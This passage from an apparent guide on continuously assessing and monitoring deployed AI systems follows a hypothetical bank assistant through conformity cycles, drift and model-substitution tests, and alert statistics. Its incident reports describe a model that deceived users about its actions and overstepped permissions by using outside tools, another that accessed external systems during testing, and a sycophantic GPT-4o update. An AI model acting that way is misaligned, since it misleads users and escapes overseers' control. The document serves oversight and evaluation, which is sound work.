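The provider writes all this into a machine-readable file that also configures the software. ETSI calls this file the operationalisation specification. Stakeholders review and approve it once, and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. ETSI does not define "significant" or specify which stakeholders have to agree.

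Every later cycle depends on that approval. If the bank's managers approved a 0.5% threshold by mistake, the software, working as designed, would report "conformant" each week with thousands of customers affected. BABL AI, which sells audits, argues that an independent professional should therefore examine the file.

After approval, each cycle follows the same steps. A trigger starts the cycle, and the software collects evidence, such as logs and test results, and computes the metrics. It then compares the metrics with the thresholds and produces a report that links each result to a requirement. The system's status is then compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. If the system has failed, the provider plans a correction, and the next cycle measures whether it worked.

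At the bank, the cycle might begin when the team rewrites the assistant's instructions to shorten its answers. The planned release triggers the simulated conversations, and one of the 300,000 contains a disclosure. The observed rate is a third of the ceiling, but the 95% upper limit is now about 1.6 in 100,000, so the release fails. The team could extend the test, and about 174,000 more conversations without a disclosure would bring the limit back under the ceiling. But the bank must write the rule for extensions beforehand, because a team that can keep adding conversations until the release passes will sometimes release an assistant that breaches the ceiling.

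In ETSI's other example, a retailer's demand-forecasting system fails a check. Every day, the software compares recent sales data with the training data, using an index that rises as the two sets diverge. The threshold is 0.20. In the sample report of 7 August 2025, the index is 0.27 after three consecutive days above the threshold. The status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and a plan to retrain the model is due by 15 August. The retrained model will need its own check when it goes live.

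ETSI does not specify whether the retailer keeps using the forecasts during those eight days. Its general rule is that the status is revoked or adjusted after a failed check, which affects what the provider can claim about the system but may not affect the system itself. The retailer can perhaps tolerate an overstocked warehouse for eight days, but the bank would want a stricter rule, for example that the assistant loses access to account records until it passes again.

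The hosted model complicates the cycle because the bank cannot test a change before the provider makes it. ETSI's approach connects the two assessments: the provider runs its own cycle and publishes its status through an interface, and the bank's software queries that status as one of its measurements. The provider must be willing to offer this interface, but APRA found limited evidence that large firms' contracts even covered notice of model updates. A good status from the provider would also be weak evidence for the bank's claim, because disclosure depends heavily on which records the bank lets the assistant access.

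### Self-assessment, third parties and certificates

ETSI offers three routes from a report to an official status. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the result. In third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and the evidence, verifies or formally accepts the provider's choice of requirements and metrics, and reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits the evidence and issues a certificate. If that body receives the evidence automatically, it could issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which software renews or revokes as new readings arrive.

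For the living certificate, ETSI makes the provider liable for supplying the evidence and keeping it intact, and the certifier liable for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. The provider still collects the measurements on all three routes. If the bank's scanner misses a kind of disclosure, a certifier that only processes the scanner's counts will miss it too.

### What NIST and ISO leave to the organisation

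The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it plan periodic reviews, monitor their systems in production and regularly reconsider whether their metrics are appropriate. NIST sets no intervals or thresholds for these checks and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

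ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to repeat its AI risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. It also requires internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. Certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. But the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so the bank could hold one while its assistant exceeded the disclosure ceiling. The organisation also chooses what to measure, how and when.

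ETSI's method requires the provider to specify a frequency, a unit and a threshold for each requirement, but the provider still picks the numbers. Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act may eventually supply some of them. A Luxembourg fact sheet, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, lists a 2026 standard on quality management but shows those on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as drafts.

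### When a check has to run again

ETSI distinguishes planned triggers, such as dates and system updates, from reactive ones, such as drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. Its method always starts a cycle when a provider deploys a new model. Other changes can matter as much, and the provider has to add them itself. The bank's list might look like this:

| Trigger | How the bank finds out | What may have stopped being true | What it repeats |
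|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Its own schedule | Anything that changed without notice | The weekly count from live conversations and a small fixed test |
| New model weights | A notice from the provider, or unexplained changes in results | Every result about the assistant's behaviour | The full simulated run and all saved attacks |
| Changed instructions or tools | Its own release process | Results that depend on what the assistant does or can reach | Tests of the changed part; the full run if access to records has widened |
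| A new group of users | A business decision | The resemblance between simulated and real conversations | Tests with new conversations written for that group |
| An incident | Staff, customers or a monitor | The claim itself, or the belief that the scanner would catch a disclosure | An attempt to reproduce the failure, and a search of old logs for similar ones |
| A newly discovered attack | Published research or a red team | The belief that the saved attacks cover what attackers do | The new attack, on the assistant in use |

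The new user group is probably the easiest to overlook, because nothing technical changes. If the bank opens the assistant to small businesses, several employees may share authority over one account, so the bank has to redefine "another customer's data" before anyone can test for it. New attacks also appear without any change at the bank, so somebody has to follow the research on them.

Scheduled checks are there to catch whatever the other triggers miss. The interval between them depends on how much harm the bank can tolerate before it notices a fault. An unannounced model change that raised the disclosure rate to ten times the ceiling would expose about 23 customers' data in a week, so a monthly check could come too late.

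Broad triggers also have a drawback. If every edit to the instructions required 300,000 simulated conversations, the team would have a reason to call its edits trivial or to stop improving the assistant. A spelling correction in the greeting might need only the small fixed test.

An incident trigger depends on what counts as an incident. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) and began rewriting its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that this followed an unreleased model's access to external systems during internal cyber testing. thezvi, a newsletter about AI, argues that OpenAI should also count attempts that it prevented or that the model abandoned. The bank faces the same choice when a filter blocks a reply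 containing a stranger's balance. No customer has been harmed, but the blocked reply shows that the assistant can produce such replies, so the bank should investigate without waiting for the filter to fail.

### Two legal rules about change

Under the EU AI Act, providers must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it or put it into use. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

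The Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in detail in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant.

These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The high-risk rules would probably not cover the bank's assistant while it only answers questions about payments, but they would if the bank used it to assess whether a customer should get a loan.

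The definition is hard to apply because the provider must know whether a change affects compliance before it can tell whether it needs a new assessment, and often it can only find out by testing. A cycle like ETSI's could provide that first test. For most of the listed uses, the provider also does the assessment itself, so no outsider necessarily approves the planned changes.

In the US, a medical device manufacturer normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits along with the device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

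According to the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan needs three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update, including the criteria the new version must meet. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

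For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanner models. The protocol could require each new version to find at least as many strokes as the authorised version on a set of scans not used in training. If a new version falls short, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker also cannot use the plan to add tumour detection, since changes must stay within the device's intended use.

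This is stronger than a promise to retest after changes, because the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it knows the result, and the regulator can reject a pass mark that is too lenient. However, it only works if someone can describe the change in advance. The stroke software's maker can do this, but the bank doesn't know what its provider will alter in the next general-purpose model. At most, the bank could plan for a replacement and state which tests every new model must pass.

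### Systems that learn while in use

Both rules are easiest to apply when a provider releases distinct versions. A system that learns during deployment may change after every conversation, so there is no release to trigger a test. If each customer's copy learns separately, one approved system can become thousands of different ones, and test results from one copy may not hold for the others.

The exception for planned changes is hard to use for the same reason. A provider must describe the changes in advance, but a system that learns in use is often meant to pick up things nobody foresaw. The provider can realistically commit only to limits, such as a minimum accuracy, a list of actions the system may never learn to take and a schedule of tests. How authorities interpret the EU exception will determine whether such limits are detailed enough.

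Learning in batches avoids much of the problem. The provider collects material from live use, updates a copy of the system, tests the copy and then releases it. The system again changes in distinct versions, but it learns more slowly. A system that learns without pause needs frequent scheduled tests, a measure of how far it has moved from the approved version, and a stored copy to restore if a test fails. Users can also influence what the system learns, and some will do so on purpose.

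Small changes can also add up. Suppose an assistant discloses data in 2 out of a million conversations a month, and that rate rises by 10% each month. No monthly comparison would reveal the change from 2 to 2.2, but the assistant would reach the bank's ceiling of 10 in about 17 months. Each test should therefore compare the system with the version that people approved as well as with last month's.

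The bank could face these problems even though its model's weights are frozen. If the assistant consults notes it keeps on past conversations, its behaviour changes as the notes accumulate. Notes saved in the wrong customer's file would also create a way for the assistant to disclose one customer's information to another, which did not exist when the bank ran its simulated conversations.

### OpenAI's checks before research, internal use and release

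A frontier model can cause harm before any customer uses it, so developers have begun to check models at earlier stages. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI planned automated tests and more in-depth reviews because developers increasingly update models without fully retraining them.

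OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the later controls into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed computing environments). For internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they act as people intend) and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that training environments for frontier models no longer have access to the live internet. Internal use brings new risks because employees can give a model access to Slack, company code and internal infrastructure.

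OpenAI also requires safety cases during training. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a system called Control Room enforces this for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent. Each job must link to an approved safety case and receives an identity number. When the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room rejects further requests, and within 35 seconds the job can no longer produce output. If Control Room fails, it rejects every request.

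That check is unusually frequent, but it covers only permission. A job can pass it thousands of times an hour based on an outdated safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this for models in external deployment and some in internal use. The company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits under EU rules to reconsider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need an update. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

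Two cases from 2026 show why one review is not enough. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reports that after more evaluations the company concluded that the model had reached that level, which meant stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

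People still make the final decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI published its thinking on safety cases for training, which it called "an aspirational north star". According to thezvi's summary, the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would have to approve the training, and staff would record dissenting views beforehand. Thezvi would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the power to block training does not rest only with senior leadership.

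### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Later that month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The earlier model had begun rolling out less than a month before. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the new model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly which actions it had or hadn't taken. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and at times it turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

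The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even a commercially valuable one, but weaker evidence about the process in general. Jain's account gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large the regression was or whether a smaller one would have passed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users. The tests may be less likely to stop a model that misbehaves in ways users like.

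Comparing a new model with its predecessor can show that it deceives more, without anyone having to agree on an acceptable level of deception. The comparison can also detect small changes if both versions answer the same prompts. If the bank's old assistant fails 40 of 10,000 prompts and the new one fails 60 of an unrelated 10,000, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 22 between equally good assistants. If both answer the same prompts, with the same totals and 35 failures in common, the old one alone fails 5 and the new one alone fails 25. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 3,000 between equally good assistants.

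The comparison excludes the 35 shared failures, so its result would be the same even if they were the most serious on the list. If both versions disclosed data in 1 conversation in 20,000, the new one would show no regression but would still expose 50 customers' data a month, five times the bank's ceiling.

Two versions of a model are likely to share faults because they often share training data, methods and tests. OpenAI hopes to create future GPT-6 models through further reinforcement learning on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model. Each of those models may inherit any fault in the base, and comparing them with each other would then show nothing unusual. Shared tests can also miss the same faults in both versions. OpenAI discovered the failures in its long-running model through internal use. Before then, comparing two versions on its existing tests would have missed those failures in both.

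For this reason, the bank needs a fixed ceiling as well as a comparison. When an incident leads to a new test, the bank should also run it on the older version. If the older version passes, the recent change probably introduced the fault, and the bank can return to it while it works on a fix. If both versions fail, going back won't help, and every clean report since the fault first appeared came from checks that could not detect it.

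## Monitoring a system in use

A test contains only the conversations that somebody thought of. Monitoring examines the ones customers actually have with the assistant, and what happens afterwards.

### What the bank can observe

| Signal | Example at the bank | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The topics, length and language of customers' questions | New topics may be harmless, and an attack may look like an ordinary question |
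| Outputs | The assistant's replies and the records it opened | A person or a grading model has to judge each reply, and may be wrong |
| Overrides | A member of staff takes over a chat or corrects a reply | A fall may mean a better assistant or less attentive staff |
| Complaints | A customer reports seeing a stranger's payment | Customers may not notice a fault, or may not bother to report it |
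| Incidents | A confirmed disclosure, or a reply that a filter blocked | The count depends on what the bank treats as an incident |

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* points out that a model's performance can fall when it receives new kinds of data, even while processor and memory use look normal, so ordinary computer monitoring won't catch the problem. Asking customers for their opinion also has problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, quotes a participant who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

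Staff can't read a million conversations a month, so they have to sample. A random sample shows how often something happens, but the bank will also want to review more conversations where failures are likely. Suppose staff review every conversation that mentions another person and find 5 failures, then review a random 1% of the rest and find 2. Each of those 2 stands for about 100, so the estimated total is 205. This estimate is rough because the 1% sample contained only 2 failures, and the true total could plausibly be from about 30 to 730.

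### Three kinds of change

Input drift is a change in what customers ask. For example, more of them may ask about loans after interest rates rise. Behaviour drift is a change in how the assistant answers the same questions, perhaps because the bank edited the assistant's instructions or because the assistant's notes have accumulated. In a silent replacement, the provider puts a different model behind the same name. This can cause behaviour drift, but it deserves separate attention because it puts every earlier test result in doubt at once.

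A small set of fixed questions helps a bank distinguish input drift from a change in its AI system. If customers' questions change but the answers to the fixed set don't, the bank has input drift. If the fixed answers change, the bank can send the same questions straight to the provider's model, without its own instructions or records. A change in those answers too suggests that the source is the provider.

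One common measure of input drift is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share of conversations about topic *i* in a reference period, *aᵢ* is its share now, and the sum runs over all topics. Suppose payments fall from 60% of conversations to 45%, loans rise from 15% to 30% and cards stay at 25%. Payments contribute 0.043, loans 0.104 and cards nothing, so the index is about 0.15. It would be zero if nothing had changed. By convention, analysts often treat a value above 0.2 or 0.25 as a large shift.

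The index doesn't show whether the assistant is doing worse. A rise in loan questions mainly means that the bank's simulated conversations may no longer resemble real ones. The index can also stay at zero while the questions within a topic change completely, so it could miss a group of attackers who all ask about payments.

### Detecting a silent replacement

One way to detect that a model has been replaced is to compare two samples of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the same prompts to a reference model and a hosted one, then tested whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. If the model's weights are secret, the bank can use answers it saved earlier from the same service as its reference.

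Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where *y* and *y′* are two reference answers to the same prompt, *z* and *z′* are two new answers, and E stands for the average. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. In the version that worked best, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. Suppose two reference answers match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two new answers, but a reference answer matches a new one at only 48%. The result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.24. If the source hadn't changed, the expected result would be zero.

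To find out whether 0.24 could be due to chance, the tester can pool the old and new answers, then repeatedly split them at random and recalculate the statistic. If the real value is higher than 95% of the values from the random splits, the tester concludes that the source has changed. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or watermarked.

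In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on coding tasks, so an endpoint that differed wasn't necessarily worse. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and its endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the work before publication.

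Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) later made frequent checks much cheaper in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking only at the start of each answer. With randomness set to its minimum, a model usually begins its answer to a given input the same way every time. For some inputs, however, two words are almost equally likely to come first, so the first word varies. Even a tiny change in the model's weights tends to make one of them clearly more likely, and the other stops appearing. To find such inputs, Chauvin and colleagues sent short prompts three times each and kept those that produced different answers.

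They then checked 53 commercial endpoints every day for 23 days, nearly always using five of these inputs and sampling each three times. If the tied words are equally likely, three samples will all show the same word one time in four by chance. All five inputs will do so together about one time in 1,000, and the study made more than 1,200 daily checks. A shift therefore had to last at least four days to count as a change. Eight endpoints changed by this standard. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a Mistral model the company redirected to a different model on 29 January. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

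The bank could afford that many times over, but it shouldn't wait four days while the assistant may be disclosing customers' data. A better plan is to run a larger test at the first sign of change. The tied-word method also reacts to harmless changes, so its alarm is only a reason to test the assistant.

A provider that wanted to deceive its customers would be harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that such a provider could recognise peculiar test prompts and send them to the genuine model. It could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, shows that this is difficult to detect because honest providers' answers also vary with their randomness settings and hidden default instructions. The company calibrated two earlier tests, including an adapted version of the one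 from Gao and colleagues, to tolerate these honest differences. With a sample of 200, neither test could then detect the replacement of 10% of requests.

The company's own method detected such a replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it never detected the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. The method also requires a copy of the weights, which the bank doesn't have. Customers who buy through a reseller can instead compare the reseller's answers with those of the official service. *KBF* (2026) reports a test of this kind that detected all 155 substitutions tested, with no false alarms in 16 controls.

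### How many outputs to check

Suppose the assistant normally misstates a fee in 0.1% of conversations, and the bank wants to know if that rate doubles. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of conversations it needs is approximately

*n* = [1.645√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + 0.84√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

where *p₀* is the old rate and *p₁* the new one. The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, *n* is about 8,000.

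In 8,000 conversations, the bank would expect 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Because failures come in whole numbers, no alarm threshold meets both targets exactly. An alarm set at 13 or more failures would go off about 6% of the time if the rate hadn't changed and about 81% of the time if it had doubled. This assumes the bank knows the old rate from long experience. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 18,500 conversations from each period.

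Detecting rarer failures requires far larger samples. To detect a rise in disclosures from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the bank would have to check about 800,000 conversations, most of a month's traffic. A sample is enough to monitor misstated fees but not disclosures, so the bank scans every conversation for those.

### What happens when the test runs every week

If the bank runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week on an assistant that hasn't changed, it should expect two or three false alarms a year, and has about a 93% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^52). The chance rises with the number of things the bank measures. With 20 independent measures, each with the same 5% rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a single week.

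The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests. Gao and colleagues used one to combine results from three sets of prompts. The bank could allow each weekly test a false-alarm rate of 5%/52, or about 0.1%, but by the same formula it would then need about 18,400 conversations a week instead of 8,000.

A sequential test is designed to be repeated as data comes in. Li's check on grading models is one, and the bank can keep the same kind of running score for misstated fees, starting at 1. Each misstated fee doubles the score, because a misstatement is twice as likely at a rate of 0.2% as at 0.1%. Each correct answer multiplies the score by 0.998/0.999, lowering it very slightly. The alarm goes off if the score ever reaches 20.

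While the true rate is 0.1%, the expected total stays at 1. The total is never negative, so its chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the expected total would exceed 1. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often the bank checks the total. If the rate is 0.2% from the start, the alarm goes off after a little over 8,000 conversations on average, and a larger rise would set it off sooner.

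The test takes longer to detect a rise in the rate that comes later. The total shrinks while the assistant behaves well, typically to less than a tenth after 8,000 conversations, and must recover from that fall before it can reach the threshold. Engineers often prevent this by never letting the total fall below 1, a method known as CUSUM. It reacts faster but will eventually raise a false alarm, so the bank has to decide how often it can accept one and set the threshold accordingly.

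### Why most disclosure alerts are false

Suppose the disclosure scanner catches 80% of real disclosures (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a month with a million conversations and 10 real disclosures, it raises 8 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 126 is real.

At three minutes per alert, staff would spend about 50 hours a month reviewing alerts. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has dismissed 100 alerts in a row may get bored and dismiss the next one too quickly. The bank could add a second check that keeps 90% of the real disclosures and discards 95% of the false alerts. Staff would then see about 57 alerts a month, of which 7 would be real. Overall recall would fall to 72%, and perhaps further if both checks have trouble with the same kinds of disclosure.

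A scanner that misses some disclosures also weakens the rule from the previous section, under which three disclosures in a week count as a failure. An assistant that makes disclosures at twice the ceiling rate fails in 84% of weeks if the scanner catches every disclosure, but in 71% if it catches only 80% of them. Developers of frontier agents now use other models to monitor them, and this monitoring also produces many false alerts for each real one because misconduct is rare.

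### Measuring recall with planted failures

The bank can't calculate recall from its alerts, because it doesn't know how many disclosures the scanner missed. It can estimate recall by planting invented disclosures, like those for testing its grading model, among the live conversations that the scanner reads. The planted conversations involve fictitious customers, and each carries a hidden label so that the bank can exclude it from the real count. If the reviewers don't know which conversations are planted, the exercise tests them as well as the scanner.

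Suppose the scanner catches 80 of 100 planted disclosures. Its recall is between about 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. If it catches 320 of 400, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%.

These ranges account for chance but not for unrepresentative examples. Perhaps 80 of the 100 examples contained a full account number, and the scanner caught 78 of them. The other 20 may have only mentioned in passing that another customer had paid the rent, and the scanner caught 2. If half of real disclosures are of this indirect kind, true recall is about 54%. The bank should therefore report recall separately for each kind of disclosure, and write new examples when the model's style changes or when engineers have used the old ones to improve the scanner.

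The bank can also use complaints as a check that doesn't depend on the staff's imagination. When a customer reports a real disclosure, the bank can look up whether the scanner flagged it. Such cases will be few, and most will be disclosures obvious enough for a customer to notice. But if the scanner missed three out of four, the bank should stop relying on its 80% figure.

### From an alert to a decision

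Participants in the NIST workshops said the plan for responding to an anomaly found by a monitor was often unclear. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* found the same gap in the research literature, where monitoring signals are rarely linked to records of who is accountable.

At the bank, a disclosure alert might go to a reviewer, who has to confirm or reject it within an hour. One confirmed disclosure is enough for the bank to contact the customer whose data leaked, and perhaps the data-protection authority. A named manager then decides whether to leave the assistant running, cut off its access to account records or shut it down. The manager can restrict access before anyone knows the cause and restore it later. A confirmed disclosure is also one of the bank's listed triggers for repeat tests.

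An alarm about a rate needs a different response, because no single conversation can confirm it. Staff can start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They regrade some stored answers to see if the grading model has changed, check for recent edits to the instructions, compare customers' topics with last month's, and send the fixed questions to the provider's model. If none of these explains the alarm, they draw a new sample, because the failure rate in the sample that triggered the alarm is probably a little too high.

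The law firm Browne Jacobson writes on Mondaq, a legal news site, that insurers may come to treat monitoring as a minimum condition for covering AI. It adds that gaps in logging and poor responses to alerts could lead to disputes over claims.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and user feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's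 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had passed its pre-release tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says that automated evaluations generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

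The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on such a trial, whether or not it gives good advice. For the same reason, a monitor that tracked only the share of thumbs-up ratings might have shown an improvement after release.

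OpenAI gives no figures for the feedback that changed its mind, so outsiders can't tell how strong the signal was or whether a formal threshold would have caught it sooner. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. It admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

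### Three faults in Claude, August–September 2025

Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August 2025 because of faults in the systems that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.
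- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
- New code deployed in the same week exposed a hidden compiler bug (a compiler translates program code for the chips), which sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. Anthropic removed the code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

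Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The faults affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had measures in place against all the known causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

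Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The first fault would also have been hard to detect because it affected so few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a 1,000-question benchmark loses at most about 8 correct answers. For a model that normally gets 80% right, chance alone typically changes the number of correct answers by about 13.

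An average over requests also didn't show how many people were affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected repeatedly because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The bank should count affected customers as well as failed conversations.

Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers. Customers could not have detected the problem in August by checking only the model's name and version, since neither had changed. They might have noticed it by regularly sending fixed questions through the live service, but they would have needed a great many questions because the problem affected 0.8% of requests.

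### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring in proportion to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. Browne Jacobson warns in its note that it remains quite uncertain how authorities will apply these duties.

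If the bank built a loan-assessment system on the hosted model, it would probably count as that system's provider and have to do this monitoring itself. Article 72 sets no sample size, frequency or alarm threshold, so a provider could in principle meet the requirement by checking 100 outputs a month, unless an authority judged that too few for the risk.

The NIST report doesn't supply the missing numbers either. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

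- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure provides a steady service
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the rules
- what large-scale effects it has on people

The report records what practitioners find difficult, such as choosing a baseline, detecting drift and judging outputs when the correct answer arrives late or never. It lists how often to monitor among the open questions. It is a good guide to where practice is weak, but it collects opinions and does not test any method.

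### Privacy limits on reading conversations

Rao and colleagues also report a conflict between monitoring and privacy. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's actions can reveal who they are. Summaries of many conversations protect people better but contain less detail about any one failure. At Anthropic, privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported as feedback. As a result, engineers couldn't examine some of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

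The conflict is unusually direct for the bank, because a reviewer who checks whether the assistant has shown Ms Khan's payments to Mr Jones has to see some of both customers' information. If software blanks out all names and account numbers first, the reviewer can no longer tell whose data appeared.

Software can compare every account number in a reply with the accounts that the logged-in customer may see, and report a mismatch without showing anyone the conversation. This catches exact numbers but not a remark about "the other Mr Jones's rent", so people still have to read some conversations. The bank can limit this reading to flagged conversations and a small random sample, which staff need in order to find the kinds of disclosure that the software doesn't flag. It can also replace names with consistent labels such as "customer A" and "customer B", and record who opened which conversation.

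## Records that tie each result to a version of the system

A test result is hard to reuse once people have forgotten how they got it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 steps towards a working attack it completes on each. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 steps when it made one uninterrupted attempt, and 10.14 when the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early. Anthropic had also raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 and switched off the safeguards that customers' requests pass through. Someone who knew only that the score was about 10 out of 16 couldn't fairly compare it with a later model's score, or tell how much the product on sale would help an attacker.

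### What a usable record contains

The bank's launch result, no disclosures in 300,000 simulated conversations, is just as incomplete on its own. The table below shows a full record of a later run of the same test. All the entries are invented.

| Item | The bank's entry | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
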